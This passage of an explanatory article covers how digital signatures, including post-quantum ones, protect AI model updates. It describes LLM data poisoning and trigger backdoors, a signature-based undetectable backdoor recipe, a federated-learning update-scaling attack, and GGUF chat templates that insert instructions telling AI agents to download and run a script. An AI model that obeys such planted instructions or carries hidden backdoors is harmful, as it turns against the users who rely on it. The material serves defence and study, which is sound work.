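# Post-quantum signatures for AI model updates: how they block tampering and backdoors, and what they cost

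## What does a signature on a model update prove?

A digital signature is a short string of bits calculated from some data and a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Software publishers have long signed their releases so that computers can reject programs altered in transit. A post-quantum signature does the same job but is designed to resist attackers who have a large quantum computer. AI models need this protection because operators repeatedly replace or patch them in production, and anyone who can alter an update in transit can change how the model behaves.

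A model update is any set of files that changes a deployed model. It may contain the full weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour), a file of differences from the previous weights, or an adapter, a small set of extra weights. It may also be only a configuration file or a tokenizer, the component that turns text into the numbers a language model takes as input. An update sent over a network to a device or server already in use is called an over-the-air update.

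### From training to use

Google describes AI application development as a series of stages, usually handled by different teams and sometimes by different companies. One team trains a large general model, another trains it further for a particular task, and the result goes into an application. Registries, also called model hubs, store models between stages for others to download. Hugging Face and Kaggle are the best-known public ones, and many companies run their own.

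Suppose a company has improved its customer-service model and wants its clients to run the new version. The training program saves the new weights to files, alongside the configuration and the tokenizer. An automated pipeline uploads the files to a registry. Mirrors, which are servers holding extra copies, fetch them from the registry. A client's server downloads the files, may keep them on disk for weeks, and then loads them into memory.

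At each of these stops, somebody has permission to write files, and an intruder who gains that permission can change the update. The intruder may slightly adjust the weights, or hide code in the model file so that it runs when the victim loads the model. Reading the files does little to reveal such changes. The model catalogue in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* lists one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes, and Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, said on the OpenSSF podcast that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious. Users find out when they run it. Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged each other's training runs by corrupting a saved checkpoint. He also mentioned several models uploaded to Hugging Face under the Llama name, only one of which came from Meta. Security researchers had uploaded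 the others to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it.

Attackers already target the delivery path of ordinary software. The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) reported that state-sponsored attackers compromised the hosting provider of Notepad++, a text editor, and redirected its update traffic to malicious servers. The attackers did not need a flaw in the editor's own code. A server that distributes model updates depends on the same kind of hosting.

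### Why a digest is not enough

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest for both a one-page configuration file and 131 gigabytes of weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) says that approved hash functions should be one-way and collision-resistant. One-way means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest fixed in advance. Collision-resistant means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, although such pairs must exist because there are far more possible files than digests. In practice, changing a single bit of the weights therefore produces a different digest.

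A user can therefore compute the digest of a downloaded file and compare it with the one on the publisher's page. This catches a damaged download, but it fails when an attacker controls the page, as happened in 2016 to Linux Mint, a free operating system. Lee's *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* reports that intruders got in through the project's WordPress site and that users downloaded a disk image containing botnet malware. A reader's comment under gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, pointing to press coverage, adds that the attackers also changed the digests on the site to match their image. A user who checked would have found a match. The project used MD5, an old hash function for which collisions are easy to find, but a stronger function would not have helped here. A model registry has the same weakness, because an intruder who can replace the weights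 can usually replace the digest published beside them.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to "https" addresses, verifies that a file came from the named server and that nobody changed it in transit. It does not detect changes made to the file before the server sent it.

Many software tools record a package's digest when they first install it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, concedes that a signature adds almost nothing visible to TLS and recorded digests while all goes well. A recorded digest shows that the bytes have not changed since the first install, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. Recorded digests help even less with model updates, because every update is a new file whose digest no earlier record covers, so the user would need a trustworthy source for each new digest. With signatures, the user needs to obtain only the publisher's public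 key safely and can check every later update against it.

### Keys, signing and forgery

The publisher, or signer, creates a pair of keys. The private key stays secret and makes signatures. The public key may go to anyone, and the verifier, the system that receives the update, uses it to check them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, gave the definition that cryptographers still use. At its centre are three algorithms:

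- KeyGen() → (pk, sk). It draws random bits and outputs a public key pk and a private key sk. The randomness is essential, since an attacker could otherwise repeat the calculation and obtain sk.
- Sign(sk, M) → σ. It takes the private key and a message M and outputs a signature σ.
- Verify(pk, M, σ) → true or false.

For correctly generated keys, Verify(pk, M, Sign(sk, M)) is always true. When the publisher signs a model, M is normally a manifest that lists the model's files and their digests, so the verifier also recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the one listed.

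These algorithms are worth something only if nobody without sk can produce a σ that passes. How much help should the attacker get in trying? Goldwasser and colleagues chose the most generous answer they could find, the adaptive chosen-message attack, which runs as follows:

1. The signer runs KeyGen, and the attacker receives pk.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages M₁, M₂, and so on, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.
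3. The attacker outputs a message M* and a signature σ*. The attack succeeds if Verify(pk, M*, σ*) is true and M* is not among the messages that the signer signed.

A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power can forge a signature on a message M* with more than negligible probability. The forgery counts as a break even if M* is random bytes that are useless to the attacker, so the definition also rules out more damaging forgeries and recovery of the private key.

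Plain RSA, the best-known older scheme, shows why it matters that an attacker can request signatures. Its signature on M is M^d mod n, where the exponent d is secret. Since (M₁ · M₂)^d = M₁^d · M₂^d, an attacker who wants a signature on M₁ · M₂ can ask for signatures on M₁ and M₂ separately and multiply them. Practical systems prevent this by accepting only messages in a restricted format, which such products almost never have. Goldwasser and colleagues justified their strict definition with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever people bring. An automated pipeline that signs every release is in a similar position.

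The definition also does not count an attack as forgery if it gets a valid signature without breaking the signature scheme. If an attacker slips a harmful file into the release pipeline and the real signer signs it, or if the attacker steals the private key and signs the file, Verify returns true.

Unforgeability depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The 1988 scheme relied on factoring large integers, and most signatures in use today rely on factoring or the related problem of discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could solve both. Post-quantum schemes keep the three algorithms and the definition of forgery but use a different problem. One family uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST derived the standard for this family, ML-DSA (FIPS 204), from a scheme called Dilithium. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of recovering secret numbers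 from linear equations containing small errors. The other family uses only hash functions, and its standard is SLH-DSA (FIPS 205), formerly SPHINCS+. A successful check means the same thing with either standard as it does with RSA.

### Which public key to trust

An attacker can run KeyGen too. If the attacker gets a device to use the resulting public key, the device will accept any file signed with the matching private key. A verifier therefore has to start from one or more public keys that it accepts without further proof. These keys are its trust root.

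Instead of the publisher's own key, the trust root often holds the key of a certification authority, an organisation that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to whom. A verifier that accepts the authority's key can then accept publishers whose keys it did not already have. Other systems keep a root key offline and use it only to approve the keys that sign releases. In every arrangement, the first key has to reach the verifier by a route the attacker does not control.

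A signature protects against a false model only if the user checks it with the genuine certificate, which users following NVIDIA's instructions can easily overlook. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. To check one, the user downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate from an address in the catalogue's web interface, and runs the verification program. An intruder who controlled both that interface and the stored models could supply a false certificate with a false model, and the program would report success. The check would fail for a user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier and used it instead. The protection therefore depends on fetching the certificate once and keeping it, a step the instructions leave to the user.

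The verifier must also specify whose signature to accept, because otherwise a valid signature from anyone would pass. IBM, which calls model signing an experimental feature, tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer was one particular IBM address.

Some users will rely on the registry instead of checking signatures themselves. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, treats this as a legitimate choice. In its account, the registry verifies the signature and displays the result on the model's page, and users decide whether to repeat the check. Users who rely on the displayed result make the registry their trust root, so the result helps against an impostor's upload but not against an intruder inside the registry. Similarly, signing completely removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only for users who run the check themselves,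 with a key that did not come from the distributor. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, goes too far in claiming this benefit without that condition.

### Integrity, origin and safety

A successful check establishes integrity, meaning that the files on the verifier's disk are identical to the files the signer signed. It does not detect changes made before signing or after the check. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises publishers to sign files as soon as they exist, because an insider could change them between training and publication. It advises users to verify the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory. NVIDIA signs shortly before publication, so it relies on internal controls to protect the files until then.

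The check also establishes origin, in the narrow sense that someone who held the private key signed these bytes. That may have been the publisher's release team, a machine acting for it, or someone who stole the key. If the publisher has guarded the key well, it cannot easily deny having made the signature, so the signature can also serve as evidence to a third party.

A signature does not prove that a model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data. Google says users can trust a signed model provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a safety test. The signature ties the statement to whoever made it, but the statement may still be false. If it is, the coalition proposes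 that users trust that signer less in future.

A failed signature check is, on its own, weak evidence of an attack. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) says a failure means that the model may have been altered or is untrusted. An incomplete download can also cause a failure, and IBM asks users to make sure first that the large weight files have arrived and that the folder contains no extra or modified files. An update program should refuse the files in either case.

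Two kinds of attack show how integrity differs from safety. The first is poisoning, which corrupts training data or training updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who buy expired or available web domains listed in a public dataset and replace the pages with their own material, which developers then collect as training data.

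A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger might be a small square of white pixels in an image, or a phrase that makes a language model drop its restrictions. Because the trigger is rare in normal use, the model performs well in ordinary tests.

A signature helps against a backdoor only if the attacker plants it after the publisher signs. If the attacker edits signed weights on a mirror, their digest no longer matches the manifest and the verifier rejects them. If the attacker poisons the training data, the publisher unknowingly signs the backdoored weights and every check succeeds. The harmful files could be identical in both cases. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, since Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by downstream users and additional safety training. A company that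 verifies a base model, adapts it and signs the result can therefore pass on a backdoor even though both signatures are valid.

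## Which attacks does a signature stop, and which does it miss?

A signature blocks changes made after the publisher signs, but not earlier ones. An attacker may act while the developer collects data or trains and signs the model, while the files are stored or sent to the user, or when the user loads and runs them. If the attack came before signing, the signature still helps investigators trace it, because it shows whose key signed the harmful files and which release they belong to.

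### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of a language model's training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, and that a few hundred are enough.

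The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their standard amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

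Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

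Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

These results do not show that 250 web pages would put a working backdoor into a commercial product. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. A different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean data only. The team did not test whether any backdoor planted in the first phase of training survives later safety training, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

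If a developer trains a model on documents that plant a backdoor, the signature helps only after someone discovers the backdoor. Operators can then use the signed manifest to identify which of their systems run the affected release.

### Signing the data as well

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes signing the training data too, so that a developer can catch poisoning. It first demonstrates the kind of attack this should prevent. Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise six types of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne, then changed the labels on 48 truck recordings to "car". These were 0.5% of the dataset, but about a quarter of the truck recordings used in training. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

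Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem because trucks are rare. If they make up a share β of the test recordings, a model that misreads every truck loses at most β in overall accuracy, here about 3 percentage points. The same limit applies to any rare class, such as pedestrians in night-time camera images. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the problem.

The experiment is small, and a program that always answered "car" would score about 84%. The clean model may have been bad at recognising trucks to begin with. If it had recognised them well, it should have lost two to three points once it stopped doing so, yet Dahme reports no loss with 48 changed labels. Dahme also tried to add a backdoor by stamping a white square on the poisoned spectrograms, the images of sound that the network reads. The square made no difference, because the changed labels alone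 had ruined the model's recognition of trucks.

The proposed defence works as follows. For each recording, a program computes

ℓ = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ digest of the audio ‖ digest of the spectrogram),

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The program then hashes these digests together in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last digest its root. Changing any label changes the root. The data's owner signs the root with ML-DSA, and the training program recomputes it before loading anything and stops if it differs. The tree also allows someone to check a single recording without the rest of the dataset. For 9,600 recordings, this takes about 14 further digests.

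Signing the data makes it possible to detect labels changed between labelling and training. If each stage of preparation signs its output, the signatures also show at which stage the change happened. They cannot show that the original label was right. Dahme counts a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, but if that company labels a truck "car" and signs the file, the file will pass the check. Dahme therefore goes too far in calling cryptographic measures the only reliable defences, and by the paper's own account, per-class accuracy also exposes the changed labels. Dahme reports that the software stops when given a poisoned manifest, but gives no measurements of how the defence performs against an attacker who tries to evade it.

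People who publish web pages don't sign them, so a developer can sign only the copy it collected. Signing that copy would help against the attack through expired web domains that Vassilev and colleagues describe. If the dataset came with a signed digest of each page, any page the attacker replaced later would no longer match its digest. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues describe would pass this check, provided the attacker put them online before the developer made its copy.

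### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without using poisoned documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof builds the backdoor out of a digital signature scheme.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The company, however, wants to sell customers a secret way of getting any loan approved. It can proceed like this:

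1. The company trains an honest model, runs KeyGen, and builds the public key into the model together with the Verify algorithm.
2. For each application, the model reads the least significant digits of the customer's details as a message and a signature, and runs Verify on them.
3. If Verify returns false, the model gives the honest answer. If it returns true, the model approves the loan.
4. For a paying customer, the company uses the private key to calculate small changes to the details that make Verify return true.

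An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model behaves normally in tests. To find an application that the honest and the backdoored model treat differently, the bank would have to produce a valid signature without the private key, which it cannot do if the signature scheme is unforgeable. Seeing some of the altered applications would not allow the bank to make new ones, because an unforgeable scheme prevents forgery even by someone who has obtained signatures on messages of their choice.

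This construction works for any classifier, but only against a tester who submits inputs and looks at the answers. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the part that runs Verify. The paper therefore gives another construction, which stays hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed training method exactly and cheats only in choosing the random numbers it starts with. The proof covers two simple kinds of model. One is a neural network with a single hidden layer. For the other, the proof relies on the hardness of lattice problems, the same family of problems that ML-DSA relies on. The paper leaves open whether other training methods allow the same trick.

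Are there ways to remove a backdoor without finding it? Goldwasser and colleagues consider three:

- The trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the training correctly. Producing one takes far more work than the training itself, and the client must also make sure that the random numbers are honest. It also requires the client to specify the training method, which is difficult for a client who hired the trainer for its expertise.
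- The client could train the model a little further. The signature-based backdoor can survive this.
- The client could add random noise to each input, which would disrupt the hidden signature. The client must know roughly how large the trainer's changes to the input are, and a trainer who knows about the noise can prepare larger ones.

Ordinary testing still finds clumsy backdoors and measures how well a model performs on typical inputs, but it cannot show that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. A user therefore has to decide whether to trust the trainer, and a signature helps by establishing who vouches for the model. If the company in the example signs its loan model, the bank can at least prove later where the model came from.

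### Malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. If every participant signs its changes, the server can reject changes from outsiders and detect tampering in transit, but the signatures do not show whether a registered participant is honest.

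Suppose the current weights are W and n participants send changes d₁ to dₙ. The server sets the new weights to

W + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

A participant who wants the model to have the backdoored weights X can send a validly signed update n(X − W), where n is the number of participants and W is the model's current weights. Late in training the honest changes are close to zero, so averaging the updates moves the model almost exactly to X. With 100 participants, the attacker only has to multiply the desired change by 100.

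Servers can defend themselves with robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot dominate. If nine honest participants each send a change of 0.01 for a single weight and an attacker sends 5, the average is 0.509, but the median is 0.01. Other methods discard the largest and smallest values before averaging, or limit the size of each participant's change.

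A patient attacker can evade these methods by keeping each change within the honest range and repeating it over many rounds. An honest hospital with unusual patients may look like an attacker, so the server may discard the contributions that would have improved the model most. The median also fails if the attacker controls more than half of the participants. Signatures help prevent an attacker from gaining that majority by posing as many participants, provided the server registers each participant's key and accepts only one contribution per key. They also let the server trace a harmful change to its sender and exclude that participant.

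### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

When the publisher signs the finished model, an attacker can target the private key or the people who control it. Anyone who steals the key can sign any model, and so can an employee with permission to publish releases. A quantum computer that could calculate the private key from the public key would let an attacker do the same without stealing the key.

Publishers can stop thieves from copying the signing key by keeping it in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key. An intruder who controls the release pipeline can still use the device to sign a harmful file. Requiring two people to approve each release protects against a single dishonest employee. Some publishers also record every signature in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A publisher that watches the log will notice a signature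 it did not make. The log makes the attack traceable but does not block it, since some users may install the update before the publisher notices.

### Changes in storage and delivery

Signatures are most effective once the files have left the publisher, because an intruder without the private key cannot sign a new manifest for changed weights. Registries are a realistic target. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an intruder had entered part of the company's production systems and obtained several service credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, but most users had to rely on its statement. A user with a publisher's public key could have checked a signed model independently, as long as the publisher did not keep the private key on the registry's systems.

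Attackers do not need to break into a registry if they can upload a changed model under a misleading name. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes the best-known example. In 2023, their company, Mithril Security, spread a false fact through Hugging Face to demonstrate the danger. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a small calculated change to the weights that alters one fact and leaves most others unchanged. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

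Mithril Security uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so a registry that screened uploads with this test would have accepted it. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention that the model gave false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company revealed the experiment.

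If EleutherAI had signed the original, a user who already had its public key and required its signature would have rejected the copy. If Mithril Security had included the original signature, the check would have failed because the edited weights did not match the signed digest. If it had signed a new manifest with its own key, the check would have failed because the key was not EleutherAI's. But a user who accepted any valid signature, or who took the public key from the misspelled page, would have accepted a copy signed with Mithril Security's key. Huynh and Hardouin instead call for cryptographic proof of the data and code behind each model, which their company was building a tool to provide. Such proof would help show how EleutherAI had trained the original, but checking a signature against EleutherAI's key would have been enough to expose the copy.

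Criminals now use the same method. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer says the uploader almost certainly inflated both numbers. A user who relied on popularity would have chosen the fake. Requiring OpenAI's signature would have exposed it, if OpenAI had signed the original and the user had checked the signature before running the program.

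Even a correctly spelled name may lead to the wrong model. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that attackers can register abandoned Hugging Face account names and recreate the old model addresses. Any system that fetches a model by one of these names then receives the attacker's version. Unit 42 found this weakness in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and thousands of open-source projects. A signature check would stop the attack, because the new owner of the name does not have the old owner's private key. TLS does not stop it, because the files do come from Hugging Face.

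A signature alone does not stop an attacker from delivering an older update (a rollback attack), because that update is also validly signed. It also gives no protection if the verifier's code is faulty.

### Harmful content in files that pass the check

When the user then loads the files, the danger may come from the publisher. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, all in GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers.

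An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer attached after the weights. The models worked normally because software that loads GGUF files reads only the parts listed at the start of the file. Days later, Mir2k changed the chat template, a small program inside the file that formats each conversation before the model reads it. Mir2k used the new template to instruct the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user copied and ran it.

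The second step was a model update from the account that had published the original. If Mir2k had signed both versions, both would have passed verification. A user who had recorded the first version's digest would have noticed that the file had changed, but publishers often change files for legitimate reasons.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, their templates inserted a false instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This works like a backdoor even though the weights are clean, so a signature has to cover more than the weights. In other formats the chat template is a separate file, and if the manifest omits it, an attacker can change it on a mirror without breaking the signature.

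After the discovery, a digest helped identify another copy. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A file with the same SHA-256 digest as one in those repositories was still available from Ollama, another registry, where it had 173 downloads. Signatures would allow broader checks, because a user could refuse everything signed with a malicious publisher's key, including files that nobody has examined yet. The publisher could create a new key, so this works best where users accept only publishers they already know.

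To protect against a malicious publisher, users need tools that examine the file's content. Some file formats also make it harder to hide things. The standard loader for safetensors, a format that stores only weights, rejects a file with unexplained bytes at the end. Düzgün also offers a program that finds suspicious templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files and writes a clean copy with the same weights. The clean copy has a different digest, so the original signature does not verify for it. A company that cleans its models this way has to sign them again with its own key.

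### Changes in memory after the check

Once the model is in memory, the signature no longer protects it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. The attacker does not need permission to write to the neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

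They flipped eight bits in the memory of a 48-gigabyte NVIDIA A6000 GPU. One flip in the right place reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80% across the five image-recognition models they attacked. A single bit can do this much damage because the models stored their weights in a 16-bit format in which five bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. A weight that large can dominate the rest of the calculation.

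The attacker must run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company shares one GPU between customers. The researchers also assumed that the GPU's error correction (ECC) was off. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence. It stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit in each small block of memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) showed that this defence is not enough. By hammering the rows next to the target harder than the others, its attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, where ECC cannot repair them. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an error that disabled the GPU about once an hour. The researchers also used the attack to gain full control of the machine, which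 would let an attacker rewrite a model's weights directly.

Neither experiment planted a backdoor. GPUHammer made models useless, which their operator would soon notice, but earlier research it cites used bit flips to insert backdoors. Both experiments used workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Chips such as NVIDIA's H100 use a different type, which the researchers did not attack. Operators of important models can avoid sharing GPUs with strangers and keep ECC on. They can also periodically recompute the digests of the loaded weights, though a flip could do damage between checks.

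### Attacks and defences compared

The table follows a model from data collection to use. "Traceable" means the attack succeeds but the signature links the harmful files or changes to a particular key.

| Attack | Effect of a signature on the files | Complementary defence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents on the web | None at first; later identifies affected releases | Filtering the data, looking for backdoors, further training on clean data |
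| Changed labels in a stored dataset | Blocked only if the owner signed the dataset before the change | Measuring accuracy for each class |
| Backdoor planted by the trainer | Traceable | Choosing a trusted trainer, adding noise to inputs |
| Malicious participant in federated learning | Traceable; outsiders blocked | Robust aggregation |
| Stolen signing key | Traceable to the key, but not to the thief | Hardware storage for keys, transparency log |
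| Dishonest insider | Traceable | Approval by two people |
| Changed weights in a registry, mirror or download | Blocked | Keeping the private key off the registry's systems |
| Model under a lookalike or abandoned name | Blocked if the verifier requires the real publisher's key | Getting the key from somewhere other than the model's page |
| Older update with a known flaw | None | Checking version numbers |
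| Malware or a harmful template from the publisher | Traceable | Scanning files, using formats that store only weights |
| Files changed on disk after the check | Blocked if the verifier checks again at loading | Limiting who can write to the disk |
| Bit flips in memory | None | ECC, unshared GPUs, repeated checks of loaded weights |

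## Why replace the signatures in use today, and how soon?

Most signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could work out a signer's private key from the public key. In December 2026 the US government also disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of today's cryptography, and later press reports suggest that an ordinary computer could exploit them.

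### What Shor's algorithm does

An RSA public key includes a number n, which the signer made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In 1994, as The Record recounts, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for factoring such numbers on a quantum computer. It works by looking for a repeating pattern:

1. Choose a number a that has no factor in common with n.
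2. Divide a, a², a³ and so on by n and look at the remainders. They repeat. Find the period r, the smallest power for which the remainder is 1.
3. If r is even, calculate a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1. Their product is a multiple of n, so each normally shares one of the primes with n, and a quick calculation extracts it. If r is odd or the primes do not separate, start again with another a.

For n = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, so r = 4. The two numbers are 7² − 1 = 48 and 7² + 1 = 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and for 50 it is 5.

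Only step 2 needs a quantum computer. For a real key, r can have hundreds of digits, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer processes a combination of many powers at once and makes them interfere, so that a measurement gives a number we can use to calculate r.

Elliptic-curve signatures have a similar weakness. The public key is a point Q = kG on a curve, where G is a fixed, publicly known point and k is the private key. For whole numbers x and y, the sum xG + yQ stays the same when x rises by k and y falls by 1, because kG equals Q. Shor's algorithm finds this repetition and so reveals k. Longer keys offer little protection. If the algorithm uses simple arithmetic methods, the number of steps grows with the cube of the key's length, so moving from P-256, the 256-bit curve that Sigstore's tools use by default, to the 384-bit P-384 makes the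 attack only about three and a half times as long.

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the signatures in use today. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers with Less Than a Million Noisy Qubits* (2025) that fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2048-bit RSA key in under a week. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours. Both estimates assume the same hardware, including one error per thousand operations, so the twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. In March 2026 a Google team that included Gidney estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography would take fewer than 500,000 qubits and a matter of minutes. It is easier to break than RSA because its keys are much shorter. These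 estimates describe the machine an attacker would need and give no date for when someone will build it.

### Why SHA-256 digests remain usable

A publisher can keep the SHA-256 digests in its manifests and replace only the signature over them. Hash functions have no known repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general quantum attack is Lov Grover's 1996 search method, which finds one item among N in about √N steps.

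To make a backdoored weights file with the same digest as the genuine one, an attacker with an ordinary computer would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ variants. Grover's algorithm reduces this to about 2¹²⁸ steps on a quantum computer, which would take 10²² years at a billion steps per second. Splitting the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

An attacker who can submit files to the signer has an easier task. The attacker could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one signed, and then replace it with the harmful one. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts on an ordinary computer. Some quantum methods need fewer steps in theory, but they require impractically large memories.

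### When an attacker could use a forged signature

Encryption is already at risk from future quantum computers, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for US military and intelligence systems, warns that adversaries are doing this. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, says the practice is a greater threat to information that must stay secret for years than to short-lived checks such as signing in to a website.

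A forged update does harm only if a device accepts it. Forgeries can therefore succeed only between the day an attacker can first calculate the private key and the day the last verifier stops accepting signatures made with it. If every verifier stops accepting the old key before an attacker can calculate it, there is no such period, and having stored old signatures doesn't help the attacker. Changing the encryption, by contrast, cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded.

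Update keys, however, are long-lived. *The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* (Stevens, 2026) lists them with certification authorities' root keys among those that organisations are slow to replace. Devices that receive a new key also have to stop trusting the old one. As Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, a device that trusts both the old root key and its replacement is still open to forgeries made with the old one.

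An update key is also an attractive target while attacks remain expensive. An attacker who breaks one can forge updates for every device that relies on it, which may be a million, whereas each recorded conversation normally has its own encryption key that the attacker must break separately. The attacker still has to deliver the forged file, for example by breaking into the server that distributes updates, as the attackers of Notepad++ did.

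After day A, old signatures also lose their value as evidence. An investigator in 2040 could not tell whether a publisher signed a backdoored model in 2026 or someone forged the signature in 2039. To settle the question, the investigator would need an independent record from before day A, such as an entry in a transparency log that is itself still secure.

### Example: a car sold in 2026

Suppose a carmaker sells a car in 2026 that stays on the road until 2041. A model in the car recognises pedestrians, and the carmaker improves it through over-the-air updates. The car accepts any update with a valid signature from one P-256 key. Nobody knows when attackers will be able to calculate the private key, but assume it happens in 2034.

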